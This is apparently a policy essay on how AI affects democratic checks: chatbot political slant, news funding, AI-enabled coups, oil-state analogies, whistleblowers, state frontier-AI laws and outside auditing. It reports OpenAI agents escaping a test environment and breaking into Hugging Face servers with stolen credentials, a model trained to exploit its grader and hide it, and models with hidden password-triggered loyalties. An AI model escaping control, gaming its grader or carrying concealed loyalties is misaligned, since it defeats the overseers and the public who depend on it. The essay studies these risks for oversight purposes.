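In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 American races, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the full counts. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican about 92% of the time. Each model refused to choose in more than a fifth of its answers. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, so ordinary users would not have seen these recommendations. When Convovo turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused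 every time in 441 of the 479 races. Its earlier choices may have depended on what it found online, but supplying the names could also have caused the change. The test can't show whether either company intended the result.

In ordinary use, the slant seems to be much smaller. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations. Just two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. These preliminary results from one product suggest that people are more likely to get answers that slightly favour their own side than to be told whom to vote for.

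The researcher Rose Hadshar has argued that AI advisers may favour the companies that make them. Those companies have a direct stake in whether governments tax AI profits, break up large firms or restrict new models, so they may have more reason to interfere on these questions than on party politics. An adviser could be fair about everything else, earn people's trust, and slightly favour its maker on these few questions. This could happen without anyone ordering it, if the staff who rate a model's answers during training prefer those that agree with their employer. For now the argument rests on incentives, but researchers could test it by asking every model the same questions about every developer and checking whether each model favours its own developer.

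The US Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud, according to The New Republic (2026). Disclosure would help users judge what they read. But an agency that decides which objectives are ideological can threaten every developer at once, as a broadcasting regulator can threaten television stations.

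### Who pays for the reporting

Chatbots depend on journalists for most new information. In Gardner's data, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the sources the AI products cited, more than the 10.8% from national outlets. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, the share from local news rose to 31%. If readers get what they need from the chatbot, the outlet that did the reporting loses the advertising or subscriptions that paid for it.

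Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, explain why the market may not solve this problem. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and its producers earn a return only if something slows the copying. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts. The effort of finding and extracting those facts also used to give publishers some protection, but AI is taking that away.

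In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a source inside the summary about 1% of the time. Part of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries for some kinds of questions more than others. The figures cover searches on all topics, so they don't measure how many visits news sites have lost.

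Even a moderate loss of readers could end some reporting. Suppose an investigation into a mayor costs $8,000 and brings 100,000 visits worth ten cents each, or $10,000 in total. If AI answers take away a third of the visits, the investigation earns about $6,700, and an editor who has to cover costs will drop it. Then no chatbot has the information, however many chatbots there are. Campaigns and influence operations are ready to fill the gap. Bot Mutiny cites NPR's reporting that they already write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

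AI companies could pay for the news they use, and some already have licensing deals with publishers. But a newspaper that gets much of its income from one AI company has a reason to cover that company less critically, just as Hungarian outlets had a reason to please the government that bought their advertising. Vincent and colleagues want journalists and other producers of information to bargain with AI companies collectively. Bargaining together should get them better terms and make it harder for a company to punish one outlet. Because this may break competition law, Vincent and colleagues also ask governments to clarify when it is legal.

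### Evidence that AI leaves voters better informed

Some experiments that directly measured what people know after using AI have had encouraging results. Page describes one with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to look into political questions became more accurate and better at telling true claims from false ones, improving about as much as people who used ordinary web search. Macdonald (2026) reports on three experiments by Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues. They invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to use a chatbot designed to explain where the parties stood on the issues they cared about, and Sevi reports large effects on the voters' knowledge.

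These results are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who told their models to persuade people. The same technology can inform or mislead, depending on its instructions. This is reassuring about today's products, whose makers mostly want them to be useful, but it means voters depend on instructions they can't see.

AI may help voters most when they would otherwise have almost no information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor and one of Hackenburg's co-authors, prepared for a local school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking an AI which candidate suited him best. Few newspapers would cover such a race in detail, and few voters would watch the whole video.

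AI can also help people check what politicians say and do. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks that users of the social network X sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots in 2025. In their survey experiment, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when both bots rated the same post, their ratings agreed only about half the time, and in about one in seven cases, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Page gives an older example from Brazil, where activists launched a project in 2016 that used software called Rosie to search legislators' expense claims for suspicious payments, and published the results.

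Rosie's findings and the replies on X were public, which makes them more useful than private answers for holding politicians to account. A chatbot that separately tells a million people about a mayor's corruption resembles the Metaketa leaflets. A public reply is more like a broadcast, and the accused politician can dispute it.

### When two AI systems count as independent

Page thinks that citizens will benefit only if competition and transparency keep any one company from having much influence over what AI tells people. Competition will discourage faults that users notice, since someone who notices a chatbot giving false information can switch to another. It works less well against omissions, which users can't easily see, or against a slant they like.

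Separate ownership protects well against deliberate suppression. If one company instructs its chatbot to hide a scandal, a rival can attract users by reporting it, much as the last unbribed outlet could in Besley and Prat's model of media capture. But separate ownership does little about errors that come from shared data. Waight and colleagues found a similar slant toward the Chinese government in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, competing companies with no apparent reason to flatter it.

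Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes on ordinary tests. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched about a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Those models are old, and the test did not focus on politics, but the result suggests that better models won't automatically be more independent of each other.

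The models in Convovo's test agreed in fewer than 10% of the races, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, so they were not copies of each other. But if a voter can predict a chatbot's recommendation from its brand, the recommendation is almost no help in judging the candidates. Asking both would at least show the voter that neither answer was neutral. Opposite slants are more useful for monitoring officials, because a chatbot that favours one party is likely to mention the other party's scandals. To pool judgements, voters need systems that are usually right and make mistakes on different questions.

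The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of independence. A better measure would be how often a second system repeats the first one's mistakes on political questions with known answers. If it nearly always does, consulting a second system helps little, even if a different company owns it. Even if it rarely does, the difference helps only voters who consult both systems or hear from someone who has.

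## How AI could weaken the checks that depend on people

A court can rule against a president, but the ruling has no effect unless police officers and officials follow it. Votes in parliament and stories in newspapers also depend on people who act on them. Rulers and employers need other people's cooperation, and those people can withhold it, which is a check on power that constitutions rarely mention. Soldiers can refuse an order, officials can delay or leak it, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their income. South Korea's Assembly voted down martial law in 2024 partly because soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. If AI could do these people's work, rulers and employers could stop needing their cooperation.

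### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over the government. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, denounced them from the top of a tank outside the republic's parliament. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building.

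The plotters planned to storm the Russian parliament building on the second night. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead the assault, refused to take part, and several generals made excuses or changed sides. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The next day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

Refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more, and the army court-martialled Xu. He was replaceable, like the congressmen Montesinos bribed in Peru. In Moscow so many people refused at once that they could not all be replaced, and each refusal made the next one safer.

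### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove the need for human accomplices in a coup. Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders to obey, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 36%. If AI that always obeys replaces seventeen of them, the chance that the remaining three all obey is 86%.

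The AI would have to be loyal to the plotters. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes two ways this could happen. A government could deploy military AI that obeys whoever is in charge, whereas soldiers swear loyalty to a constitution. Or a developer could give its systems a hidden loyalty that the buyer fails to detect. 80,000 Hours expects armed forces to be cautious about deploying AI, but thinks fear of a rival could rush them.

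Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. But every past coup needed willing people, so that record is weak evidence about a time when few would be needed. However, armies still depend on people to fuel, repair and transport their equipment, and a group that captured one ministry would be far from controlling a country. An elected government could use the same technology more gradually, by replacing officials who might object with software that follows its instructions. In countries like Hungary, where backsliding was mostly legal, this seems at least as likely as a coup.

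### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Ordinary people could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because elections make them and partly because they need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need has given states reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, elections might continue, but a government could ignore what voters wanted with fewer consequences. Politicians might also rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use some of the profit to lobby for rules that let them replace more.

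Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about money in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people both because people bring in revenue and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Suppose that educating a child costs the state 100 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by 400. With a tax rate of 30%, the state gets 120 back. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 100, the state gets back only 30 and loses 70. A government that needs the parents' votes may still pay for the child's education.

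People's power over their government then depends on whether their votes still constrain it once their paid work no longer does. Retired people offer some evidence that votes would. They do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet governments in rich democracies are notoriously afraid to cut their pensions. The test is imperfect, because pensioners have working children and most workers expect to grow old, so people who can still strike would also object to a cut.

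*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment would shrink the market for much of what companies sell, and angry voters could restrict AI long before they became powerless.

### What oil revenue did to democracy

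The nearest precedent is oil, which can make a government rich without much help from its citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil also made governments less democratic, on average. A state that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy.

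The damage was greater in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, the model predicts these changes after five years:

| Yearly income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Ross notes that large discoveries seem to have had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

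Two other results matter for the comparison with AI. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people than oil, did no such harm. This fits the idea that governments respond to people whose work they need. But when Ross accounted for how much of a government's revenue came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. The loss of taxpayers' leverage may therefore explain only a small part of the effect. Patronage and military spending seemed to explain a little more, but much of it remained unexplained.

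Countries that depend on oil may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, oil made no clear difference to whether countries became democratic, because a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better deals. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries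 with it.

Choosing a dividing year after seeing the data can make a weak pattern look strong. Andersen and Ross answered this objection by showing that their result held for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990, and they had an independent reason to expect a change around then. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later used a statistical method to estimate missing data, and his results supported theirs. Ahmadov pooled the results of many studies in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably across regions and institutions.

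Government oil revenue has probably helped dictatorships last, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that countries ended up 8% less democratic on average than they would have been without their largest discoveries, but finds no significant change in India or Colombia, which were already fairly democratic. Botswana relied more on mineral exports, mainly diamonds, than any other country in Ross's data. It has held multiparty elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed throughout.

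### How far the comparison with oil carries

These cases support the view that democracies with strong institutions can survive a windfall, but they can't show what happens when a government stops needing people altogether. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, but Norwegians still earn wages, pay taxes and staff the army. Botswana's government needs soldiers and clerks as much as any other. Oil replaced some of the revenue that citizens provide, and AI could replace their labour as well. Oil also runs out, so governments have a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them.

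How an oil state treats its people seems to depend on whether its rulers fear a revolt. Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt, and Oman's sultan did face an armed rebellion when he came to power. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolts much less threatening. If they are right, autocracies rich in AI would tend to resemble Equatorial Guinea more than Oman.

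The history of oil also suggests a problem with the obvious remedy of taxing AI profits and sharing them out. Oil began to protect dictators when governments took the profits from private companies. A government that took most of the profits from AI would likewise depend less on its citizens, even if it paid them a generous income. If AI companies kept nearly all their profits instead, the main worry would be their influence over the government. Norway's experience suggests that a government can take most of the money and still answer to its citizens, but Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before it found oil. A country that wants the same result with AI revenue would need similar institutions before the money arrives.

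### When change outruns correction

Even a government that wants to correct an imbalance of power may act too late. If an advantage doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold between elections four years apart. Nobody knows whether any company's or government's lead will double even once, and if its rivals improve just as fast, the ratio between them won't change.

Courts can be slower than elections. The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for monopolising internet search, won in August 2024, and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. If a company's lead over its rivals doubled every year, it would grow about thirtyfold in five years. Because of this delay, which Deutsch called lag, a remedy designed for the original lead would be far too weak.

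In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would have happened if the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 had taken ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. They argue that AI could speed up research this much while people still thought, and institutions still met, at their usual pace. When the US drug regulator considered the first Covid vaccine in 2020, for example, its key meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its results. One possible reason is a rule that requires 15 days' public notice.

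Some checks are quick. South Korea's Assembly acted within about three hours, and in parliamentary systems a majority can dismiss the government at any time. These checks work fast when the abuse is obvious and the rule is clear, but less well against a slowly growing advantage whose dangers people still dispute, which is the kind the arithmetic describes. AI could help auditors and judges get through evidence sooner, though *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects human judgement and fixed schedules to remain a bottleneck.

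### Whether an AI system would refuse

People can check power by refusing orders, and AI might preserve that check if it could refuse them too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, and it wants Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

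Such a refusal could in one respect be stronger than a person's, because a model has no family for a dictator to threaten and, if its training has worked, every copy will refuse. But copies that behave alike can also help the plotters. Suppose one refusal is enough to stop a plot. If twenty commanders decide independently and each has a 5% chance of refusing, they will stop it 64% of the time. With twenty copies of one model, each with the same 5% chance, that figure may be as low as 5%, because the copies are likely to make the same decision.

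Deciding when to refuse an order also takes good information. The Moscow plotters claimed to be acting lawfully, announcing that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice-president had taken over. Officers could see the crowds and telephone people they trusted, but a military AI system might know only what its operators told it. A system that refuses too readily can also obstruct a legitimate government. In 1914 nearly sixty British cavalry officers in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than act against armed opponents of Irish self-government, which the elected House of Commons supported. Their refusal weakened the government, and few people today would want an AI system to do the same.

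Outsiders also can't easily verify that a model will follow such a rule. They can read Anthropic's constitution and test the public version of Claude, but those tests would reveal little about a different version running on a government's own computers. Anthropic says that the constitution covers its mainline models, and that it has trained some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Laws that make developers disclose their rules can't establish whether the models follow them.

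The developer can rewrite the rule and retrain the model. A government might pressure it to do so, and anyone who obtains a copy of the model's parameters can try to train the refusals out. The engineers who did the work or saw it happening would be best placed to notice, and they could refuse or go to a journalist. An AI system's refusal therefore still depends partly on whether people inside the company that made it are willing to refuse. If AI takes over most of the engineering, fewer people will be able to object.

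One partial remedy is to require several people who don't answer to the same boss to approve any change to these rules. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Ideally, the choice of approvers would prevent either the company or the government from changing the rules alone.

### Whether power would stay dispersed anyway

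None of this will happen if AI turns out less powerful than its developers expect, or if no developer gets far ahead of the others. 80,000 Hours accepts both possibilities. It adds that people who hold power now, including voters and the media, will fight to keep it, and that would-be dictators may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

Widely available models would help, though having the same model doesn't give everyone the same power. If a ministry can afford to run a million copies and an opposition party only a hundred, the party has one ten-thousandth of the ministry's AI labour. That disadvantage is hopeless in a contest of force or mass persuasion, but it matters much less for exposing abuse, where one good investigation can be enough. Such models are therefore likely to help journalists and auditors more than people who have to resist an army.

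Institutions may also adapt, as they did after industrialisation. When factories created great fortunes and terrible working conditions, many countries eventually gave more people the vote, taxed incomes, broke up monopolies and limited working hours. But workers won much of this by threatening to strike, and governments that needed mass armies had reason to keep their soldiers' families content. If AI removes that leverage, later reformers will have less to bargain with. People who want a guaranteed share of AI profits, or limits on automated policing, are more likely to get them while employers and governments still need their work.

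### Whether concentration would reduce other dangers

80,000 Hours sets out reasons why some concentration of control over AI might make the world safer. A developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, one dominant country would face little risk of war with another great power, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. Having fewer developers would also reduce the risk of an accident even if each were no more careful. If each of ten developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

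But a sole developer might not stay as careful as the ten developers. No competitor could take its customers, and few outsiders would know enough to criticise its work. If it also controlled the government, it could get away with not learning from its mistakes. 80,000 Hours also points out that the struggle to become the sole winner could be more dangerous than ordinary competition. A country that expects permanent defeat has reason to take desperate risks, so the race would be most dangerous just before it ended.

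The case for concentration is much stronger for particular dangerous capabilities than for AI as a whole. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the smallpox virus, and World Health Organization inspectors visit both. This limits misuse without giving either laboratory power over any government. AI is harder to restrict this way because a model that can help with virus research can also write laws or run a company. Developers can still block help with biological weapons while selling access to everything else. Rivals can also agree to slow down and let inspectors verify that they have done so, which would reduce the pressure to race and allow more than one of them to remain in the field.

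## How outsiders can detect and correct misuse of advanced AI

A company can replace an engineer who refuses to help it misuse a model, and has little reason not to unless outsiders might find out. Self-correction takes five steps: detect, publicise, contest, decide and reverse. The problems with Britain's poll tax were easy to detect because every household got a bill. Detection may be the hardest step with a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models, because most of the evidence is on its own computers.

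### Models that only their makers can test

More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. They said that both companies had struggled to control these models in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Readers can't check how large the gap is, but some gap clearly exists, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

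Once a company releases a model, rivals, researchers and millions of users begin to find its faults. They can't test a model that the company uses only internally. That model could also be the most useful one for gaining power, since nobody else has anything as good at writing software or planning a campaign. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may still be right, because it keeps the model from criminals. But then only employees and a few invited outsiders can notice if the company misuses it.

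### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and did not describe the violations.

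Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and said talking to METR was his job.

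Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material he shared with other companies and understood that senior colleagues supported this work. They also write that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because OpenAI had not removed her access to an executive's account, and that she reported it within minutes.

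Outsiders can't judge between these accounts while OpenAI's evidence stays private. Developers need to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, some of which could be used to do serious harm. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on which account is right. If they can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators are allowed, the safest course is to have none. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for these conversations, which would help whichever account is right.

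### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they set a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares the main provisions:

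| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
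| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Publishing it helps critics hold the developer to its own promises. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the developer writes the framework, so it has a reason to make its promises vague. New York requires the same frameworks as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state also gives a new office in its financial regulator the power to make further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so the office could require more precision without a new law.

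Incident reports help officials detect problems, but they do little to inform the public. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. It also defines incidents narrowly. For example, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

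The California law places only weak requirements on internal models. A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. For models it keeps to itself, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. Amendments to the bill made these assessments confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

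Whistleblower protections help employees who detect misuse report it to people who can correct it. California protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a grave danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights. But these provisions don't cover an employee who goes to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR. The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature but doesn't have to, so a warning can stop with one official. Illinois protects similar employees who report to the authorities, and a general labour law in New York protects people who report dangers to public health or safety.

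The laws are weakest on the last two steps. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is a fine. For the smallest company covered, a $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue. California's law does not let anyone order a developer to withdraw or retrain a model, and the law firm's comparison lists no such power in the other two states.

The larger gap is that the laws address catastrophes, and people can misuse power without causing one. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crimes a model commits without supervision, or a model that escapes control. An executive who used an unreleased model to influence elections would usually fall outside that definition. So would a model secretly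 loyal to the head of the company, as long as it hurt nobody, because it would be under the control its maker intended. All three laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### Outside assessors and who chooses them

Illinois's audits are more than a year away, so outside inspection now depends on what developers agree to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

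Visiting during development has a clear advantage over testing a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit, is sending a team for six weeks without accepting payment, and it has published the conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

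- OpenAI approves the visiting staff and decides whether they get any further access they request.
- Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it.
- OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors is real progress on detection, but the results on its most secret models go no further than one of its own committees. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered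 that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo and Transluce can at least describe the limits publicly, so if OpenAI refuses an important request, readers will know to trust the findings less.

Under a voluntary White House scheme, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. When the companies signed the underlying accord in September, President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to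 voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in weak rules, and none of them can see inside the others' laboratories.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different system. For a random group of factories, auditors were assigned by lottery, earned a fixed fee from a common fund and faced occasional re-checks. They were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois forbids AI developers to make an auditor's pay depend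 on the result, but it lets them pick the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

### Access, published rules and hidden loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended giving several independent institutions access to highly capable systems, which would help legislatures and auditors detect and contest abuses. If a ministry uses AI to produce a 5,000-page bill overnight, a legislative committee needs a comparable system to find a clause that weakens an audit. The institution also has to be willing to maintain this capacity. The US Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

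When outsiders use AI to investigate misuse, their terms of access matter as much as the model's capability. A legislature investigating a developer would be unwise to do all its work on that developer's servers, where the company might see its questions or cut off the service. It could use a competitor's model for part of the work, or have someone independent of both the company and the government run the AI system.

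Published rules for model behaviour help outsiders detect misuse. If a chatbot avoids a question about a minister, users can check the rules to judge whether this is company policy or a fault. Without published rules, the company can explain any slant as an accident. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out such rules for its main models, but a special version for a government customer may follow different ones. Developers could publish a list of these exceptions and give the military details to a legislative committee.

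Published rules can't reveal a loyalty that a developer or a rogue employee has deliberately hidden, and conversation with the model may not reveal it either. Suppose the loyalty shows up in one prompt in a million and auditors try 100,000 prompts at random. Their chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 10%

Auditors who can only converse with a model have almost no chance of finding a hidden behavior that is triggered by a secret password. They do better when they can examine the model's internals and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the one that could only converse with it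 failed.

This is encouraging, but those teams knew that something was wrong and had the training data that caused it. A developer hiding a loyalty in a model could withhold or falsify the training records. Auditors would therefore need logs that no single employee can alter, and the buyer would need proof that it received the version the auditors examined. That proof is easy to provide, because a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file changes if anyone changes a single parameter.

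### What Rosie found in Brazil

AI can also help outsiders watch the officials who use it. For example, the Brazilian project Operação Serenata de Amor built Rosie, software that checks officials' expenses. The project is named after a popular chocolate, in reference to a Swedish politician who lost the chance to become prime minister in 1995 over purchases on an official card, including a Toblerone.

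Members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies can claim back meals, travel and other costs, and the Chamber publishes the claims. Rosie, a program built by a volunteer project, checked them for meals at improbable prices, receipts from companies that had closed, and expenses on the same day in places too far apart. One deputy had claimed for thirteen meals in one day. In early 2017 the volunteers sent the Chamber more than 600 suspicious claims by over 200 deputies, worth about R$380,000. Some deputies repaid the money, but most of the complaints led to no repayment. The project then had Rosie post suspicious claims on Twitter, where anyone could ask the deputy for an explanation.

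Rosie made abuses easier to detect and publicize, but the Chamber still judged its own members. The abuses Rosie found were also small, averaging about R$600 a claim, because those leave receipts. Brazil's federal auditors had to spend days on site to uncover larger abuses such as the overpriced road. More capable AI might uncover such cases by comparing contracts with company and property registers. This would require the government to publish those records, which officials who fear the comparison can try to prevent.

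Software that flags suspicious expense claims will also flag honest ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are improper, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 improper claims and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims will be honest. Someone has to check them before naming anyone, though better AI could do much of the checking. Repayments may understate Rosie's effect, since deputies who expect scrutiny may never submit a doubtful receipt.

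### Whether better understanding would be enough

Rose Hadshar is more hopeful about tools that improve what people know. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) argues that because control of information has often played a part in coups and democratic backsliding, improving information should matter too. AI could improve public understanding more than any earlier technology, for instance by tracing where a claim came from or showing how reliable a speaker has been.

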